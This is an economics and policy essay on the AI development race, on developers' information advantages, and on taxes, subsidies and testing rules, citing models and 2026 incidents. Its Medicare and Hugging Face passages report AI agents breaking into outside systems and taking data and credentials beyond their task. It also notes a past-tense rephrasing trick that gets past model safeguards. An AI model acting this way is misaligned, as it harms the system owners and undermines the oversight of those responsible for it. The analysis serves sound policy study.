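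Even an enforceable agreement between the firms would not protect the public in the lowest range, because both firms prefer racing to pacing there. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to society.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing in the middle range also requires a short enough delay before each firm can see what the other is doing. Companies develop models internally before releasing them, and the longer this lasts, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. Visibility supports pacing here because a firm can respond if its rival stops pacing, which gives each firm a reason to continue. In the 2016 model, information could make a race more dangerous because developers could use what they learned only to decide how much safety to give up.

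In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose instead that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a certain limit. If detection is slow, each prefers to let the other stop first, and both may continue until a disaster occurs. The same happens if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can lead both firms to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

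### When a bigger disaster does not deter anyone

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers would not hold back no matter how bad the possible disaster were, because the loser of the race would suffer it too.

Suppose the first company to deploy AGI wins $100bn and the second gets nothing. Whoever deploys first, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each company D. If a company expects its rival to deploy anyway, its expected payoff is $100bn − 0.1D if it goes first and −0.1D if it waits. Going first is better by $100bn, whatever the value of D. If D is $2,000bn, the winner loses $100bn on average and the loser $200bn. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each still wants to be first. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D because a larger disaster lowers the expected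 payoff from deployment without reducing the incentive to deploy first.

The cost of the disaster cancels out of the comparison only because waiting does nothing to prevent it. Suppose a company could lower the chance of disaster from 10% to 9% by holding back. With D at $20,000bn, waiting would save it an expected $200bn, twice the prize, so it would wait. Restraint has some effect of this kind in Gan's model, where each developer's own research adds to the danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, where a rival may respond by slowing down. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before the race begins whether to develop AGI safely. In that model, cooperation can last if the cost of failure exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's conclusion therefore applies best late in a race, when each side believes the other will deploy regardless.

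### An experiment with paid players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The experiment paired participants, recruited online, as rival companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

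Players earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points a round, and Unsafe always paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, and could reach 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups.

The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no hazard externality, and the only incentive to take risks came from the contest. That incentive was large. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival would win outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

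Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. In a plan registered beforehand, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount, about a third of a standard deviation.

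The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players with usable data. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival had chosen it, though the link was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

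The experiment shows that many people will accept a serious risk to themselves in order to win, and suggests that they respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking more risk themselves. It can't show how much of this the competition caused, because every group faced the same contest and nobody played without a rival. The participants also played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, so the results may not apply to companies with boards, lawyers and years to plan.

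### What developers have said and done

Public statements by the heads of AI companies suggest a situation like the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would like to slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier", and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

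Such statements are easy to make, and a joint slowdown could suit the leading companies even if the danger were small. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention might mainly protect established firms and their profits. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies want to work together to prevent catastrophe but fear breaking competition law.

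Some developers' behavior fits the racing models. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Such a pledge binds a developer even while its rivals continue development, and Gan's model suggests the developer would be tempted to break it. Still, one former employee's criticism and one company's change of policy could have other explanations.

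Competition doesn't always stop a developer from slowing down. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and later shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, although no agreement bound its rivals to do the same. But lawsuits, bad publicity and a planned sale of shares also raised the company's private cost of another incident.

Even in a racing model, a short pause only slightly reduces a developer's chance of winning. With Gan's κ, if a developer falls a month behind two equally advanced rivals, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to just under 32%. A pause of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a developer would accept the several-year delay that Gan's common rule requires. But it counts somewhat against Tan's prediction that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will fail to deter developers, since at least one slowed down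 for a while after a much smaller incident.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain just as much from getting ahead.

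The accord could make the race less dangerous if it led developers to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe when they race from 75% to 53.6%. The developers undo part of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. Combining the 25% safety share with a common rule on speed lowers the chance to 4.1%.

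## What developers know that buyers, regulators and the public do not

Outsiders can reward careful developers and penalise careless ones only if they can tell them apart, and most of the evidence stays inside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, but much of this never becomes public.

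### What stays inside the company

Training data affects safety because it shapes what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from learning about biological threats. A regulator or auditor who knew what went into a model would therefore understand its dangers better. Secrecy about data can also hide the use of copyrighted work from its owners.

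A developer's internal test results would help buyers choose a model, regulators decide whether it is safe to release, and investors estimate the risk of lawsuits. All three usually see only what the developer chooses to publish. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they can't repeat its training to check how the developer made it, because training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

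Developers can also choose not to disclose incidents, even to the victims. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October 2026 that they could choose whether to report break-ins by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Spending on safety is hard to judge even when a company publishes a figure. Suppose a developer announces that 20% of its computing power goes to safety. Some of that might go toward stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, which pleases buyers but does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. An outsider would have to look at the individual projects to know how the developer used the 20%.

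### Models that never leave the company

Developers also use some AI systems only within the company, for work such as writing code or running experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026) call this "internal deployment" in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Some of these systems are more capable than anything available to the public, and they may have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that may have permission to change the company's code or start training runs.

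When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, so a regulator learns something even if the developer says nothing. A model used only inside the company produces none of this information. Kwon and Casper show how this can keep even a regulator with strong legal powers from acting. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials can't request documents about a system they don't know exists, and without the documents they may never find out about it, so a developer could run a powerful system internally for years unnoticed. The bill would also ban companies from deploying systems that break its rules, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the ban wouldn't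 cover internal use.

New York's new law requires developers to register, which helps officials identify whom to question, but they don't learn from registration what to ask about. The information they do get can also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March, the system may be able to do things that the January assessment didn't cover.

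In 2026, some outsiders, including Hugging Face and the Australian government, first encountered internal models when the models' agents got into their computers. In June, an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release got into an Australian government website, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

### When buyers cannot recognise a careful developer

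In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers of better cars withdraw because buyers can't recognise quality. The same can happen with just two kinds of AI developer. Suppose businesses buy yearly licences for an AI system. Supplying a licence costs a careful developer $90 and a careless one $40. A customer who could tell them apart would pay up to $120 for the careful developer's system and up to $50 for the other. Each sale would therefore create a gain of $30 if the developer is careful and $10 if not.

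Customers who can't tell careful systems from careless ones will pay at most the average value. If half the systems on the market are careful, the average value is $85, which is less than the $90 a careful system costs. Careful developers then stop selling or stop being careful. Customers come to expect careless systems and pay no more than $50, although they would willingly have paid the full cost of a careful one.

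The result depends on how common careful developers are. If they make up 80% of the market, customers will pay up to $106 a licence, and careful developers can stay in business. They need a share of at least four sevenths (about 57%) to do so. Even above that share, careless developers earn more. At a price of $106, a careless developer earns $66 a licence, compared with $16 for a careful one.

In this example, showing customers reliable test results could solve the problem, because they value the extra care at $70 and it costs $50. But suppose $60 of that $70 is protection for strangers. A fully informed customer would then pay only $10 more for the careful system, or $60 in all, which wouldn't cover the developer's $90 cost. Publishing test results helps buyers get the safety they want for themselves, but it doesn't make them pay for safety that protects other people.

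### An experiment with good and poor AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are poor. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could use their own judgement or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins (about $0.10) for every correct answer and learned after each round whether they had been right.

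Good systems were right 90% of the time, and poor ones, which the researchers called lemons, were right 15% of the time. From earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to manage about 55% by themselves. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. The groups also saw different information:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
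- With partial disclosure, they saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons.
- With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify every lemon.

Each of the six groups with no or partial disclosure had 50 participants. Only one group, of 30 people, had full disclosure, and nine of its ten systems were lemons.

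The accuracy scores were incomplete but still useful. With six lemons, a randomly chosen system would be right 45% of the time, so participants would do better to decide for themselves. Ruling out the low-scoring systems leaves four good ones and two lemons, and a random pick from those six would be right 65% of the time. With nine lemons, the same method leaves one good system and three lemons, and a random pick would be right only about 34% of the time.

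Partial disclosure did not significantly change how often participants used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. It raised earnings per ten decisions by about 36 coins when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six, which is equivalent to roughly one more correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins and could easily have been due to chance.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins for every ten decisions, or about three more correct answers. Participants still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always choose a system that was right 90% of the time. Their reluctance cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, or about five correct answers.

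Participants who saw only names learned little from 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. As a result, they used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were poor.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that information gaps harm the adoption of AI. Partial disclosure left usage unchanged, however, so their evidence is stronger on how well people choose than on how much AI they use. The experiment can't show whether careful developers would leave the market, because the simulated sellers couldn't change their prices or withdraw. Participants also learned within moments whether an answer was right, while a business has no comparable way to learn whether the model it uses has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster.

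### Precautions that outsiders cannot see

In the earlier example, a $1bn precaution was worth $2.375bn to outsiders, but they wouldn't pay for it because the developer could take the money and skip the work. They might try to pay for results instead, by offering a bonus if no disaster happens. The precaution raises the chance of that from 99% to 99.5%, so it adds only 0.5% of the bonus to the developer's expected income. The developer also saves $0.125bn in expected damages, which leaves $0.875bn for the bonus to cover. If B is the bonus, the developer takes the precaution only if

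0.005 × B ≥ $0.875bn

The bonus would have to be at least $175bn. Outsiders would almost certainly end up paying it, in return for protection worth $2.375bn.

The bonus has to be so large because observers learn very little about a developer's care from a record without disasters. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer took the precaution should raise that estimate only to about 50.1% if no disaster follows. If accidents were small and frequent, and skipping a precaution raised their number from ten a year to twenty, outsiders would soon notice.

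OpenAI's failure to run its monitoring software on the July tests was a case of hidden action, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI's customers could know about it until OpenAI told them.

### Who faces which problem

Buyers face hidden information when they choose a model and hidden action after they sign, since the developer can cut back on monitoring without telling them. Investors face similar problems, because managers may know about undisclosed incidents when investors buy shares and may become less careful afterwards. Even fully informed investors would care mainly about losses to the company, so in the earlier example they would still ignore the 95% of the harm that falls on outsiders.

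Hidden information can lead a regulator to set the wrong rule. If the true chance of disaster is 1% but the regulator believes it is 0.1%, the $1bn precaution seems to save only $0.25bn, so the regulator won't require it. Hidden action is a problem even when the rule is right, because the regulator can't tell whether developers are obeying it.

Members of the public usually have no contract with the developer, so they can't demand a lower price or better terms. Hidden information harms them mainly because they can't protect themselves from risks they don't know about. For example, Hugging Face might have strengthened its defences in June if it had known what OpenAI's agents could do.

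### Secrets, unknowns and disagreements

A regulator can lack a reliable estimate of a risk even if the developer isn't keeping anything secret. Information is asymmetric when the developer knows something that the regulator doesn't, but there can also be shared uncertainty, where neither knows, or a belief disagreement, where they sincerely draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

A developer's unpublished tests might show a 1% chance of disaster while the regulator assumes 0.1%. The company already has this information, so the task is to get it disclosed, for example through a duty to report, an outside auditor or legal protection for employees who speak up.

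A demand for documents will not reveal a dangerous capability that nobody has looked for, and a developer may have no record of other weaknesses until somebody looks for them. Bengio and colleagues treat such gaps in scientific understanding separately from information asymmetries. They cite findings that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's safeguards. In another study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as other models on standard tests.

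Somebody therefore has to pay for testing. A duty to publish results could discourage it, because a developer that must publish bad results may prefer not to run the test. It makes more sense to require particular tests or to fund independent researchers to run them.

Experts can also disagree after seeing the same results. Suppose a $1bn precaution would halve the risk of a disaster that does $500bn of harm. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 0.01% would expect the precaution to prevent only $25m of harm, so it would refuse in good faith to buy it, even if it had to bear all the harm itself. A regulator that puts the chance at 1% would expect the same precaution to prevent $2.5bn of harm. Disclosure would not settle this disagreement, because the developer is not hiding anything. More research might, if both sides agree in advance which results would change their minds. Otherwise,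 somebody needs the authority to decide.

When a developer says that a risk is tiny, outsiders can't tell whether it has reassuring test results, is hiding alarming ones or is just optimistic. Secrecy can also prolong uncertainty that developers and outsiders share. If only one company has access to an internal model, nobody else can look for the dangers it has missed.

### Eighty-three days at Medicare

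In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament. The dates are Australian:

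- 19 June: the agent broke into the website and retrieved public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, which it found during a review of earlier tests.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
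- 15 September: the staff confirmed that the website had a security flaw.

The first 54 days look like shared uncertainty. OpenAI has said that it learned of the break-in only in August, and the government's systems had not detected it either. Closer monitoring of the tests might have shortened this period, but a duty to report incidents would not have, because neither side knew about the break-in.

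For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the break-in and Services Australia didn't, so a reporting deadline could have helped. The government added to the delay by taking nine days after the email arrived to get the news to the prime minister's office.

Until it read the email, Services Australia didn't know that its website had a flaw that let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. The damage seems to have been small. The website held statistics rather than patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The delay may have done more harm elsewhere, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks after the Medicare break-in. If OpenAI had discovered the first break-in immediately, it would have had time to tighten its controls, although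 it had also failed to act on what one of its teams saw in late May.

The email was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Later that month, OpenAI said the model had retrieved some. The company may have learned this after sending the email, but the agency couldn't tell whether it had. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

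### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. If rivals could copy new methods for free, companies would have less reason to pay for developing them. A detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property and model security as legitimate reasons for withholding details of training data. Kwon and Casper add that information given to a regulator might leak through a security breach or become public under transparency laws.

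The strength of this objection depends on what a developer would have to reveal, and to whom. A model's weights are valuable to rivals and thieves. Rivals would learn much less about how to build the model from a finding that it can help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer could give that finding to a regulator without publishing it. Telling Services Australia about a flaw in its own website revealed no trade secret.

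Kwon and Casper argue that other industries already let officials check dangerous work while protecting commercial secrets. US nuclear inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data, and drug companies must give the regulator their trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale. Doing the same for AI would require secure facilities and officials who could understand what they saw. The Medicare case partly supports developers who doubt that governments are ready, since Australia's systems didn't detect the break-in. An office that held the secrets of every leading developer would also attract spies.

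But a company can be secretive without being secure. Kwon and Casper note that properly protecting a powerful internal model could include cutting it off from the internet and watching for disloyal employees. These precautions cost money and slow the work, so competition gives developers a reason to skimp on them. If a developer keeps inspectors out on security grounds, nobody else can check whether it is guarding the model well.

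## Taxes and subsidies

A regulator that can observe what a developer does can use a Pigouvian tax to make taking care worthwhile for the developer. The tax equals the external harm an activity causes, so whoever decides on the activity faces its full social cost.

### A tax on expected harm

In the earlier example, a release carries a 1% chance of $500bn of harm, and a $1bn precaution would halve that chance. Suppose the government replaces any damages the developer might owe with a tax on the expected harm, due before release. (If damages stayed in place, the tax should cover only the 95% of the harm that the developer wouldn't already pay for.)

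The tax is $5bn without the precaution and $2.5bn with it, so the developer spends $1bn on the precaution to save $2.5bn in tax. Releasing the model then costs the developer $3.5bn, the same as it costs society, so the developer has a reason to cancel a release that would earn less.

Suppose the regulator can't see whether the developer took the precaution, so it has to charge the same tax either way. The developer gains nothing by paying for a precaution that nobody can see, so the regulator should assume it was skipped and charge $5bn. A developer that expects to earn $6bn will pay the tax, skip the precaution and release. One that expects to earn $4bn will cancel, even though its release would have been worthwhile with the precaution.

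Competition can also weaken the tax. Even a developer that paid for all the harm would refuse the precaution if taking it also meant losing $2bn in business to rivals. To change that decision, the regulator would have to charge over 20% more than the expected harm, which would overcharge the developer for the risk that remains after the precaution.

The regulator also needs a good estimate of the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that the tax does not achieve the first-best outcome if developers hold different private beliefs about that risk.

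### What to tax

Because expected harm is hard to measure, many proposals would tax something else.

| Tax base | Link to danger | Ease of measurement | Ways to avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Loose | Fairly easy | Move the computing abroad |
| Tokens sold | Very loose | Easy, if companies report honestly | Use the model internally, or run it on one's own machines |
| Revenue × misalignment score | Closer, if the score is sound | Revenue is easy, the score is not | Train the model to score well, or give it away |
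| Assessed risk | Closest | Hardest | Hide bad results, or don't run the tests |

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for making AI more efficient, lists data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company performs as possible bases for a Pigouvian tax. Taxing electricity or carbon makes sense if the harm is pollution, but a model's danger depends on what the computing is for. A company would owe the same tax on a thousand hours of chip time whether it used them to answer recipe questions, train a model to break into computers or test the model's safeguards.

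Exempting safety work from a compute tax would help only if officials could recognise it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. The tax would also raise the cost of harmless uses. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study comparing the tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

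Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and developers often charge by the token. In *Position* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez call for research on a tax that adds a percentage to this charge. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe the government $0.10 for every $1 of tokens it sold. Sales to other businesses would be exempt. Companies can misreport how many tokens a model used, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the counts. If the checks failed, the provider would charge a standard rate for that type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the system from the inside.

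A token tax would miss systems that developers never sell, such as the research prototype mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, suggest a tax aimed more directly at danger:

T = R × M

R is the revenue from an AI system, which stands in for the size of its impact. M is a misalignment score from 0 to 1 that measures how far the system's effects depart from what people want. The tax would be zero for a perfectly aligned system and equal to all of the system's revenue for a completely misaligned one. To calculate M, Konya and colleagues would compare the system with a record of what people around the world want. They would build this record by having a representative sample vote on statements about the future. They acknowledge that no one yet knows how to make this comparison reliably.

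Even with a perfect score, revenue could be a poor guide to impact. A developer could never owe more than $2bn on a model that earns $2bn, even if the model's expected harm were $5bn, and might owe nothing on a dangerous model that it gave away or used only internally. Konya and colleagues also note that the harm from a misaligned superintelligence might have no upper limit, and they leave open how to tax it.

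Taxing the assessed risk itself would avoid these problems, but it could discourage testing, as a duty to publish results could. The regulator could tax untested models at a higher rate, but it would still need to know whether the developer had reported all its results.

### Correcting harm and raising revenue

Faivre and Cen distinguish three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share AI's costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for regulation. A tax can serve more than one of these aims, but they conflict. A tax for raising revenue works best when people change their behaviour little, while a corrective tax is meant to change behaviour and often raises less money when it works. In the example, the government collects $5bn from a careless developer but only $2.5bn from a careful one.

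Most proposals for token taxes are meant to raise revenue. Irwin and colleagues worry that AI will replace workers and so reduce governments' revenue from wage taxes. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations, partly because they think it would hold back innovation less. A careful developer and a careless one with the same sales would pay the same token tax, so it would give neither a reason to be safer.

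The revenue could still make AI safer, depending on how the government spent it. Charles Jones has suggested that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He found that spending 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most of his scenarios. In the United States, that would be about $290bn.

Faivre and Cen's July 2026 account of recent measures includes no enacted tax aimed at the safety risks of AI models. By then, Virginia's lawmakers had approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund, and Senator Mark Kelly had proposed that technology companies finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Neither proposal would charge a developer more for releasing a more dangerous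 model.

Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, whereas other laws often need a supermajority to get past a filibuster in the Senate.

### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

A tax on computing power makes both safety and performance work more expensive, so it could make AI more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model to find out when this happens. In the model, developers compete for a single prize. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a developer's chance of winning. If a disaster occurs, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

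Each developer's performance p and safety s follow from how it divides its computing power:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B are constants that measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents β and α show how quickly performance and safety improve with more computing power, and θ shows how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety is expressed as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means three-to-one odds, or a 75% chance.

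Jensen and colleagues find that if the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half, and computing power becomes so cheap that a developer buys four times as much for each purpose. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ:

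- If θ is 2, the odds are doubled and then divided by four, so they end up half as good. Cheap computing makes AI more dangerous, and a tax would help.
- If θ is 0.5, the odds are doubled and then divided by about 1.4, so they improve by about 41%. A tax would make AI more dangerous.

The case for a compute tax therefore depends partly on how quickly AI gets harder to control as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues try a range of values for θ but do not estimate it. They also solve their model numerically for many combinations of inputs, so their results are observed patterns rather than mathematical proofs.

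They also found that giving only one developer a small discount on computing power can make a disaster more likely, because the developer may spend much of the benefit on performance. A large enough discount makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. In effect, the government would be choosing the winner. The result also assumes that developers want performance only to win, and it may not hold if they value having advanced AI sooner.

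In the model, when one developer fears a disaster less than its rival does, subsidising the less cautious developer is safer for many combinations of inputs than subsidising the more cautious one. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, the other may cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the less cautious developer eases the pressure on it, so it can spend more on safety, while its cautious rival still won't take many risks to catch up.

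### Taxes when there is more than one kind of technology

A tax can also influence which technology people develop. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who wrote the racing model) considers two competing technologies, either of which might turn out to be harmful. Industries choose which one to use, researchers choose which one to improve, and people can discover the harm only through use.

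Without regulation, both industries and researchers ignore the harm. Gans shows that a tax set in advance, equal to the expected harm from each industry's use, can lead to the first best under these conditions:

- The government can set a different tax for each technology and each industry, and can tax a technology that nobody has used yet.
- Everyone agrees on the chance of harm and revises it in the same way as evidence comes in.
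- The chance that research succeeds rises with effort according to a particular formula. This rules out a separate problem, in which too many researchers crowd into the leading technology.
- The harm depends on which technology industries use and how much they use it. Developers have no precaution to take.

The last condition means that the result doesn't solve the problem of unseen precautions in the earlier example.

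Suppose a technology is worth $10 per use and has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case each use does $15 of harm. The tax equals the expected harm of $6 per use, so people use the technology. If it proves harmful, the tax rises to $15 and people stop, unless researchers have raised its value to $20 per use. It can therefore make sense to keep improving a technology after it has proved harmful. Gans finds that a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, partly because a ban would also block the improved version.

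Governments may find it hard to tax a harm that nobody has demonstrated. Suppose researchers have improved technology A so that each use is worth $20, but it has proved to do $15 of harm per use, and the government taxes it by that amount. A new technology, B, is worth $10 a use and has a 40% chance of doing the same harm, but it isn't taxed. Users gain $5 from A and $10 from B, so they choose B. Society would do better with A, which yields $5 a use after subtracting the harm, than with B, which yields an expected $4. Gans finds that in such cases the government should tax A at less than the full harm. Making users pay damages for any harm that occurs can work even better, because people who choose B would then expect to pay too.

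The argument for improving a harmful technology depends on the harm staying the same as the technology improves, as Gans assumes in the main version of his model. In Li Gan's racing model, danger rises with capability, so the harm from an improved version might exceed its benefits.

### Subsidies for safety research

A government could subsidize safety precautions instead of taxing risk. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than $0.875bn would persuade the developer to take the precaution. As with the tax, the government would have to check whether the developer had taken it.

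A subsidy does less than a tax to stop releases that aren't worth the risk. With the subsidy, releasing the model costs the developer about $0.25bn in expectation, while the cost to society is still $3.5bn. A developer that expected to earn $1bn would go ahead, and taxpayers would have covered most of the cost of its precaution.

But subsidies can pay for research that a tax would leave unfunded. Consider the earlier example of a safety technique that ten developers could use, which would prevent $25bn of expected harm. A developer taxed on its own expected harm would save only $2.5bn by inventing the technique. If the research cost $10bn, no developer would pay for it alone, but it would still be worth the government's money.

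In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for customers to buy secure products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public AI safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on capabilities than on safety, but that American politicians resist rules that would slow only American companies. A credit could make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so developers would still have just as much to gain from winning the race.

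Subsidies could even speed up the race by freeing money for capability work. If a developer already spends $1bn a year on safety, a 20% credit gives it $200m to spend on chips without requiring any more safety research. The government could pay only for spending above the previous year's level, but developers might then relabel capability work as safety work. Gan notes that genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

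Extra safety research could be valuable even if capability research didn't slow down. Gan's paper on allocating computing power uses the same scenario as the racing model, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In it, a regulator moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, especially early, because what researchers learn then reduces the danger for the rest of the period. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, capability research stays on schedule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. Letting the regulator also take computing power from capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point, unless customers give up more service.

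In that model, the regulator decides how much computing power goes to each use. A subsidy would leave that decision to developers. They might divert computing power from customers to safety, as Gan's regulator does, or they might use the public money to replace what they were already spending on safety.

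## Testing and approval when developers and regulators disagree about risk

A tax or subsidy lets the developer choose how much care to take. A government can instead set that amount directly, for example by requiring ten weeks of safety tests or limiting how many people may use a new model. Economists call the first price regulation and the second quantity regulation. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked when each works better.

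### Setting a price or setting a quantity

If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, ordering tests and paying for them would lead to the same amount of testing. Suppose a tenth week of testing would cost the developer $100m and be worth $100m to society. The regulator could order ten weeks of tests or pay $100m for each week, and the developer would test for ten weeks either way.

The choice between a price and a quantity rule matters when the developer's costs differ from what the regulator expected. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997) explains that a price fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quantity rule fixes the amount and leaves that cost uncertain.

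Suppose each further week of testing costs the developer $10m more than the week before. Suppose also that every week turns out to cost either $20m more or $20m less than the regulator expected, with equal chances. A developer under orders tests for ten weeks regardless. A developer that receives $100m a week tests for eight weeks if costs are high and 12 if they are low. Whether this flexibility helps depends on how quickly the value of testing falls:

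- If each further week is worth only $2m less than the week before, the payment does better by an average of $16m. Extra tests are still valuable in week 12, so it makes sense to do more when they are cheap.
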